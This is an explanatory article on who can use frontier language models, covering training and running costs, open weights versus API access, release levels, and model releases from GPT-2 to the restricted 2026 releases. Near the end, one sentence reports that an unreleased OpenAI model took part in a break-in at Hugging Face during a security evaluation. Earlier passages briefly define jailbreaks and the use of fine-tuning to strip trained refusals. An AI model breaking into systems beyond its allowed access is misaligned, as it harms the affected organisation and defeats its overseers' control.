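# Access to the most capable language models and whether they reach the public

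## What it means to have access to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build one by running a neural network over trillions of words, most of them from the internet, and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. One model can translate, write software, explain chemistry and hold a conversation, which is why the European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Regulatory discussions in Britain and the United States often use "foundation model" or "frontier model" instead (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*). A frontier model is a general-purpose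 language model at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

Most people never use a language model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, combines a model with a content filter, and Gipiškis and colleagues classify the combination as an AI system. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) explains that a chatbot's maker may also add a user interface, external moderation tools, and logs of how people use the product. All of these are separate from the weights, so a person who obtains only the weights does not get them.

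### What it costs to train a model and to run one

Training is expensive because each step requires both making predictions and correcting the weights, and a developer repeats the step across an enormous body of text, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes much less computation and doesn't change the weights. According to *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, the most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023.

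That figure leaves out most of what companies spend on computing to develop models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Final runs were also a minority of such spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai.

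A single use costs very little by comparison. The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A token is a word or part of a word. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs just under five cents. The price of a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

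Small charges add up to large sums when millions of people use a model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Few organisations can pay for development on this scale, but a very large number of people can afford to use the result. Those few organisations therefore decide who else may use a frontier model.

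### Weights and API access

A developer can let outsiders use a model while keeping the weights on its own computers. Customers then send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another, and receive only the answers. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model.

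With API access, every request and answer passes through the developer's systems. The developer can log requests and screen them with a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it classifies as dangerous. It can also close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Classifiers and account monitoring are safeguards, measures meant to stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers also train models to decline certain requests, a safeguard called trained refusal. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. When a new jailbreak circulates, a developer that has kept the weights private can change the model or its filters, and the fix reaches every user at once.

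Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, without sending requests through the developer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples, and can use this to remove the trained refusals. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Publishing the weights is permanent in practice, because deleting the files from the developer's site doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines.

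The features of locally run models that raise concerns about misuse are also valuable to many ordinary users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that running a model locally keeps sensitive data in-house, guarantees that the same version stays available, and allows any adaptation the user wants, all of which might matter to a hospital or a laboratory. It also warns that locally run models are hard or impossible to monitor, so a malicious user can adapt one unseen.

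Anyone who downloads the weights of a large model still needs expensive hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated what two leading open-weight models of early 2025 required. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 405 gigabytes of memory when stored at one byte each. A single Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and costs roughly $25,000. With working space included, the model needs at least eight of these chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the model's original, higher precision, the chips cost about $300,000. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, required about $256,000 of hardware.

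Most users of open-weight models avoid these costs by renting machines or by paying a company to host the model for them. A hosting company can monitor its own customers for misuse, much as the original developer would, but anyone with enough hardware can run the model without a hosting company. Smaller models require less hardware. DeepSeek also published reduced versions of its reasoning model R1, and the smaller ones run on a personal computer.

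### Six levels of release

Developers can choose from several arrangements between total secrecy and total openness. Writers on the subject commonly use a scheme from Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models on its website. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. The table shows one language model for each level, based on where its developer first placed it, and the powers the developer keeps.

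| Level | Example | See how people use it | Block requests | Withdraw access | Fix faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher (DeepMind) | Yes; all use is in-house | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Only for versions still held back | Only for versions still held back | Only for versions still held back | Before each new stage |
| Hosted | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all users at once |
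| API | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes, customer by customer | Yes, for all users at once |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B (Meta) | No | No | No | Only by publishing a new version |
| Fully open | BLOOM (BigScience) | No | No | No | Only by publishing a new version |

At the fully closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Hosted access lets people type to the model and read its replies on a website or app. API access also lets customers build the model into their own products, test it systematically and in some cases fine-tune it on the developer's machines. A downloadable model is not fully open if its developer withholds the training data or other components. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, developed BLOOM, a fully open model, in public. The developer of a fully open model can restrict its use only through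 the licence. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, but Solaiman observes that such terms are difficult to enforce when nobody can see what users do.

A developer's control over a model drops most between API and downloadable access, because outsiders then get their own copies of the weights. With API access or anything more restricted, the developer can reverse a release decision within days. In 2022, Meta took down a public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after members of the public pointed to risks such as disinformation.

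Control through an API is incomplete. Customers can share passwords, and outsiders can learn things about a model from its answers. The research collective EleutherAI used GPT-3's API to work out model sizes that OpenAI had not disclosed. A rival can also copy part of a stronger model's ability by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Distillation is one route of diffusion, the spread of models, or the means to make them, from one organisation to others.

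Hosted and API access are the practical basis of structured access, an idea that has shaped much of the later debate. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), which introduced the term, describes developers allowing "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of handing it out, so that people can use its safe capabilities without the dangerous ones becoming generally available. The developer has to restrict what users may do and prevent them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a plain-language summary by Shevlane, adds that the developer can reverse its decisions, narrowing or ending access if it discovers serious harm.

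### Who gets access, and when

Staged release fits awkwardly among Solaiman's levels because it describes a timetable, while the other five describe forms of access. The developer gives a model, or successive versions of it, to increasingly large groups so that it can study the effects before the next step. OpenAI did this in 2019 with four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months. Each stage can use any form of access, but the plan works only while the developer keeps control of what it has not yet released. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

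Solaiman treats the choice of users as separate from the form of access. A developer can open a hosted service, an API or a download page to everyone, or only to people it selects. Restricting who can download a model works poorly, since an approved researcher can pass the files to someone who was not approved. Restrictions work better on a service that the developer runs itself, and most of the terms that companies now use for restricted models refer to this kind of access.

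Limited release means giving a model only to selected users, either as the first stage of a staged release or with no plan to widen access later. Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. For example, a security company might have to prove its identity and line of work before it can use a model to look for weaknesses in software. General availability means that any customer in a supported country can use a model, usually for a fee. It does not guarantee access to the model's weights or its full range of capabilities.

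Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without releasing it. On Solaiman's scale, such a model is fully closed. The company's engineers may still use it to write software, and its researchers may use it to develop the next model, while people outside the company cannot test what it can do.

A single model can be at several of these levels at once. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced together on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all eligible users. Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) describes the safeguards on Mythos as looser rather than absent,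 and adds that organisations get access through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A programmer who pays for Fable by API has general availability, while a laboratory in the life-sciences programme has trusted access. Neither receives the weights. It is therefore more useful to ask who can use which of the model's capabilities, and on what terms, than to ask whether the public has the model.

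People can also have different levels of access to the same open-weight model. In early 2025, a company with $256,000 to spend on chips could run DeepSeek v3 privately, while a student could send it requests through an API for about a dollar per million output tokens.

Public debate about the most capable language models often confuses whether the public should get them with whether it will. The answer to the first question depends partly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, and partly on how much one fears a few companies keeping a powerful technology to themselves. Answering the second question means forecasting what companies, their rivals and governments will do. A person can believe that wide release would be dangerous and still expect it within a year because competitors will catch up and publish their models, or want everyone to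 have the best models but expect companies to keep them private.

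## Who held the strongest models from 2019 to 2025, and when the public got them

The first widely publicised dispute over releasing a language model concerned GPT-2. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced the model on February 14, 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could often continue a short opening for a page of coherent English. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, its training code and its training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses its researchers feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. The researchers said they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew other teams could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field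 time to discuss the risks.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model followed on November 5, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might publish something similar, and the demand for harmless uses. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million version. It also gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security research, so GPT-2 was in staged and limited release at the same time.

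OpenAI's partners studied how persuasive and how detectable GPT-2's text was. When Cornell University researchers showed people news articles, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI's August update. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% doesn't apply to the model's unfiltered output. In a later survey that rated the text's credibility out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

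Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had earlier estimated that a working system might need 99.9% accuracy or better. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts raises 10,000 false alarms for every million genuine posts it checks.

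By November 2019, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that this had given it the confidence to publish the weights. This evidence was limited, because people who download a model can use it unobserved, and until November OpenAI had published only the less capable versions.

How long OpenAI could withhold the full GPT-2 depended on other laboratories. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. Several developers followed OpenAI's example and held back their own largest models. On August 20, OpenAI reported that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, published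 one trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI released its own more than two months later. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also staged the release of its model, Grover. Its head, Oren Etzioni, praised OpenAI's intent but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### GPT-3 and the models that stayed private

OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3. The model had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper on May 28, 2020, and two weeks later began offering it to selected customers through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this: sales would pay for research, the model was so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights anyway, and an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. Its staff reviewed each application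 built on the API before it could go live, and favoured narrow uses over ones that let people generate unlimited text on any subject.

In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for its own products. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). On November 18, 2021, nearly 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, crediting better safeguards.

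By then GPT-3 was no longer the strongest language model. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had finished Gopher in December 2020 and published nothing about it for a year. The table gives the history of GPT-3 and six later models.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Made | Published | Who could use it at publication | When outsiders first could |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
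| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | About October 2019 (estimate) | May 2020 | OpenAI | June 2020, selected API customers; November 2021, any developer in a supported country |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | December 2021 | DeepMind's researchers | Never |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | Not disclosed | Announced May 2021; paper January 2022 | Google staff | August 2022, small groups in a test app; March 2023, a smaller version in Bard |
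| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | Not disclosed | March 2022 | DeepMind's researchers | Never |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Not disclosed | April 2022 | Google staff | March 2023, a smaller version for selected API customers |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | May 2022 | Researchers whom Meta approved | May 2022, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | July 2022 | Anyone who accepted the licence | July 2022 |

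MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, roughly measures the gap between the public and private models. GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly, Gopher 60%, Chinchilla just under 68% and PaLM 69%. OpenAI caught up during 2022 with GPT-3.5, a set of improved versions of GPT-3, which scored 70%. For more than a year before that, the best language models in the world were closed to the public.

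*Scaling Language Models* (Rae and colleagues, 2021), the paper describing DeepMind's Gopher, found that larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text but were also better at recognising toxicity. The paper argued that developers could deal with many harms after the initial training, through fine-tuning, monitoring and controlled or staged release. DeepMind nevertheless restricted Gopher to its own researchers. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, later explained that DeepMind wanted to reduce the spread of things "that can cause harm if not aligned further", meaning without more training to make them behave as intended.

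LaMDA was Google's conversational model. In *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on human ratings made its answers safer but did not remove every problem. They warned that people might not realise they were talking to a machine, or might attribute a personality to it. They also warned that someone could use it to imitate a particular person's way of talking, either to damage that person's reputation or to spread misinformation. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly said that LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him.

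Chowdhery and colleagues found in *PaLM* (2022) that Google's largest model associated Muslims with terrorism and violence. They advised against using it in any product without first studying the risks of that use. All three teams worried mainly about offensive, biased or deceptive text, and none set out what a model would have to achieve before the public could use it.

Meta and BigScience released their models in reaction to this secrecy. Meta argued that restricted access stopped researchers from learning how large models work and from fixing their faults. Meta also limited access to its own model, OPT, as TechTalks' *Can large language models be democratized?* (2022) described. Anyone could download the smaller versions, up to 30 billion weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for the largest, and the licence ruled out commercial use.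 BLOOM, released two months later, was the first model of GPT-3's size in this group that anyone could download.

### Cottier's study of how GPT-3's abilities spread

Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, investigated why it had taken two years for outsiders to get the weights of a model like GPT-3. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, was published at the end of 2022. It includes case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of the nine met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required that a model be trained to predict text, that its training take at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, and that it use every weight in every prediction. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, collected dates, costs and team sizes in a database, and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

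Cottier found that DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 seven months after GPT-3's publication, and that Meta shared the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 after 23 months. DeepMind finished its model, Gopher, in December 2020, but the public did not learn of it for another year. Cottier counted Meta's OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because it scored about 2% worse across 14 benchmarks, the largest difference his definition allowed. In November 2022 he was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was yet available for anyone to download immediately.

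Computing power was the main barrier. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, he estimated totals of about $49 million and $6 million. The GPT-3 figures are very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million for the final run. Much of the fall in cost came from better chips, as Meta used ones up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Meta could also draw on two years of published methods and free software, and it needed a core team of 11 people, compared with 25 at OpenAI.

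Other costs were small by comparison. In an average project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, and Cottier estimated that collecting GPT-3's raw training text cost roughly $660,000. The experience of the research collective EleutherAI supports his conclusion. Its volunteers tried to replicate GPT-3 using donated chips, but could not get enough and ended with a model of 20 billion weights. Skilled engineers were the next scarcest resource. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known model like it came from a well-funded AI company or a collaboration that included one.

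Running a finished model was much cheaper than training one. Rethink Priorities estimated that someone with the right skills could generate 150 million words with BLOOM in a day for $240 of computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Cottier concluded that anyone who wanted to limit the spread of such models should focus on training.

OpenAI's strongest competitors, Google and DeepMind, already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thought they had mainly lacked the insight that very large language models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, though he thought anything from one to 18 months was plausible. OpenAI's most capable rivals learned far more from its published results than they would have from the weights it guarded. Access to the weights would mostly have helped less wealthy organisations.

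Delaying publication was therefore another way to slow diffusion. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. A senior member of OpenAI told Toby Shevlane that the laboratory had delayed the GPT-3 paper by months and had found the wait nerve-racking because another group might have published first. These estimates are rougher than the dates in the table because they depend on Cottier's guess about how quickly each team could have written up its work.

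### How ChatGPT changed Google's choices

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on November 30, 2022. It ran on an improved version of GPT-3.5. Developers had been able to buy access to similar models for months, but now the public could use one without writing code. More than a million people signed up within five days.

Google had been demonstrating LaMDA, a chatbot model, since May 2021. Before ChatGPT's launch, Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason the company had not released its language models. She said everyone in her management chain was genuinely worried about them "falling into the wrong hands". Google was wary of using them even in its internal products. At a staff meeting in December 2022, the head of its AI research, Jeff Dean, said Google had more reputation to lose than a small start-up and had to move more cautiously.

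Google's caution did not last long. On February 6, 2023, it announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA. A Google advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. On March 14 Google announced an API for PaLM, at first for selected developers and with a smaller model than the one in the paper. A week later it opened a waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain, and in May it dropped the waiting list and made Bard available in more than 180 countries and territories.

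Google had done more testing in those few months and could use a smaller model that was cheaper to run, but LaMDA had not suddenly become safe. The larger change was that the public already had a rival's chatbot, so holding back no longer kept the technology from anyone. The concerns Turc described may well have been sincere, but they were strong enough to keep a model private only until a competitor offered an equivalent.

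Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic opened access in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

When ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-4, that it had not released. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. In the meantime, more than 50 outside experts tried to make the model produce harmful answers, and OpenAI trained it to refuse more of their requests. Some members of the public had already used GPT-4 without knowing it. Microsoft revealed on the day of the announcement that its new Bing chatbot, in limited preview since February, had been running on the model.

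OpenAI's report on GPT-4's safety also attributed the delay to fear that a release would push competitors to rush and cut corners. Expert forecasters consulted by OpenAI suggested reducing this risk by waiting another six months and launching more quietly than it had with GPT-3, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, and anyone could use it in ChatGPT for $20 a month, with a limit on messages. For the first time since Gopher, the strongest known language model was available to the paying public.

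For the next two years, companies usually sold their best models within months of finishing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly overtook one another, and each needed customers to pay for the next round of training. There were still delays; OpenAI, for instance, showed test results for its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it to subscribers until April 2025.

### The LLaMA leak and the rise of open-weight models

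The weights of a model better than GPT-3 became freely available through a leak. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, its successor to OPT, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. As with OPT-175B, researchers had to apply, and Meta approved them case by case for noncommercial work. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread too widely for removal to work.

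Cottier had found no leaks among the models he studied and had left leaks out of his analysis. OPT could also have leaked, since Meta gave every approved researcher a complete copy. Anyone could download a clearly better model than GPT-3 33 months after GPT-3's publication, but that model became public against its developer's wishes.

LLaMA was also easier to run than GPT-3. Meta's researchers reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. They had built on DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind never released Chinchilla, but publishing the method helped Meta make a small, strong model, which then leaked. Within two weeks of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had the smallest version running on a laptop, and researchers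 at Stanford University had fine-tuned it to follow instructions for less than $600.

Meta published its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 and allowed most commercial uses. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's launch, it released Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well on many standard tests as GPT-4 had at launch.

DeepSeek then came closer still. In September 2024 OpenAI had previewed o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On January 20, 2025, four months after that preview and less than seven weeks after the full version of o1 came out, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, with a licence that let anyone use and modify it. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored about 72% and o1 about 76%.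 R1 had nearly caught up with the best model on sale, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, which was not yet on sale.

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model, but kept its weights private.

### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

Cottier predicted with 70% confidence that the three leading developers would become more secretive about their models, and they did. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety, whereas the GPT-3 paper had given all three. Cottier was also 65% confident that Google would publish fewer of its best language models. Google has since kept the weights of its flagship Gemini models private while publishing those of a smaller family called Gemma.

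Cottier also gave a 70% chance that, over the following five years, at least one developer would both stay within about a year of the best models and deliberately share what it had made. This held through 2025, although DeepSeek fit the description better than Meta, his example. He expected the front-runners to stay more than two years ahead of other developers, but DeepSeek, founded only in 2023, came within months of them.

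The technology writer Ben Dickson was more pessimistic. In May 2022, responding to Meta's description of OPT as a step toward democratising access, he argued that competition over large language models had "reached a point where it can no longer be democratized". TechTalks published his article, and The Next Web republished it five days later as *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* (2022). Dickson pointed out that even with free weights, running OPT-175B took a machine costing about $400,000. He expected models to become larger and more expensive, and power to concentrate in a few wealthy companies. He predicted that businesses would rent models through APIs, and that independent laboratories would need partnerships with big technology firms to pay for their research.

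Much of this came true. The cost of the largest training runs rose from millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. Most businesses rent their models, and Anthropic took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, which also supply much of its computing.

Dickson was wrong about who would be able to use the models. Six months after the article appeared, anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT for free, and four months after that, the "next GPT" of the headline was on sale for $20 a month. He was also wrong about running a model independently, because he assumed that a given level of ability would keep requiring very large models. By March 2023, hobbyists were running models on ordinary computers that rivalled GPT-3 on many tests. *Who Will Control Cutting-Edge Language Models?*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI published after ChatGPT's launch, more accurately predicted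 that users would be able to choose among models from many companies, partly because computing keeps getting cheaper.

The forecast was most accurate about the ability to build a frontier model. DeepSeek said the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost only $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and the company was backed by a hedge fund that had already bought thousands of advanced chips. Universities and volunteer groups, which Dickson particularly had in mind, produced no frontier model between 2019 and 2025.

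## Who holds the strongest models in 2026, and who may use them

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest language models that the public can use in late 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks such models with its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine tests. In the current version, introduced on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so a developer can't easily raise a model's score by training it on the answers.

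Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on November 17 with 62 points, up from GPT-6 Astra's 57 in October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 59, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 57. On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis placed slightly above Carbon.

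Meta is well behind. Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points in November, although that score doesn't cover a second version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta used to publish the weights of its best models but now keeps them private, so the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies: Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), and DeepSeek.

In July, Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's best public model. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published, scored 46, which was 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests between those dates, which may account for part of the wider gap. Fable 5.2 has since raised the top score by seven points.

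Positions near the top change within weeks. On September 3, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the index, behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a flagship model for June, but Google still hadn't released it. Eight weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, and Fable 5.2 overtook it less than two weeks after that.

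The Artificial Analysis index ranks the strongest released models, but companies may have better ones in internal use that Artificial Analysis cannot test. OpenAI staff, for example, were using GPT-6 Astra weeks before its launch, and the company disclosed in July that one of its unreleased models had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

### Why so few companies compete

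OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. An Nvidia H100 cost $25,000 in early 2025, and newer chips cost more. Even at the H100's price, 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion, not including buildings and electricity.

The firms that own most of this equipment are spending at a rate few others could match. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports their planned capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as data centres and chips. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they plan to spend as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

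These totals cover far more than language models. Amazon's includes warehouses, and much of the computing goes to cloud customers such as Anthropic. A start-up can therefore develop a leading model without building its own data centres, but it has to persuade investors to cover billions of dollars in bills and find a cloud company with enough chips to rent out.

Heavy spending hasn't guaranteed a leading model. Amazon and Microsoft plan to spend more than Meta, but neither has a model near the top of the index. Meta scores slightly below Moonshot, a much smaller company. Z.ai, whose computing budget is a small fraction of OpenAI's, makes GLM-5.3, one of the strongest models that anyone can download. High costs better explain why so few companies lead than how those companies rank, and smaller developers have still been able to follow some distance behind.

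### The restricted releases of 2026

Before 2026, the leading companies usually sold their best models to the public at launch. But on April 7, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a small number of organisations. OpenAI and Google also limited the release of some of their models later that year. The table shows the number of days from each announcement to general availability, which usually means availability to paying customers.

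| Model | Announced | First users | General availability | Days | What the public version lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | A small group of selected organisations | Never; Fable 5, a public model of the same class, followed on June 9 | 63, to Fable 5 | No public version of this model |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | The public | June 9; suspended within days, restored July 1 | 0 | Full help with cybersecurity and biology |
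| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | A small group of vetted partners | Never | None | Fable 5 is its public version |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | Partners vetted by the US government | July 9 | 13 | No separate restricted version known; OpenAI made "many changes" during the government's review |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme | By the following week | About 7 at most | The strongest cybersecurity capabilities |
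| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | Vetted cybersecurity experts | October 13 | 13 | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | Cybersecurity companies | November 10 | 13 | Not disclosed in detail |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | The public | November 9 | 0 | Full help with cybersecurity and biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Vetted organisations that apply | Not by early December | None | Fable 5.2 is its public version |

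In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It offered the public a model of the same class 63 days later. Anthropic also widened access to the unrestricted line by extending Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through standing verification programmes.

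OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 with the Trump administration's approval, ending the company's first restricted release of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that a government-curated access list was not sustainable in the long term. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose the first users through its own programme and promised paying customers access "in the coming days". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published the following week, confirmed that the model was on sale in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and through the API.

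Google gave no date for public release when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as writing that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google planned to give access next to paid API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its top consumer plan. It then widened access faster than planned. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers at the same time.

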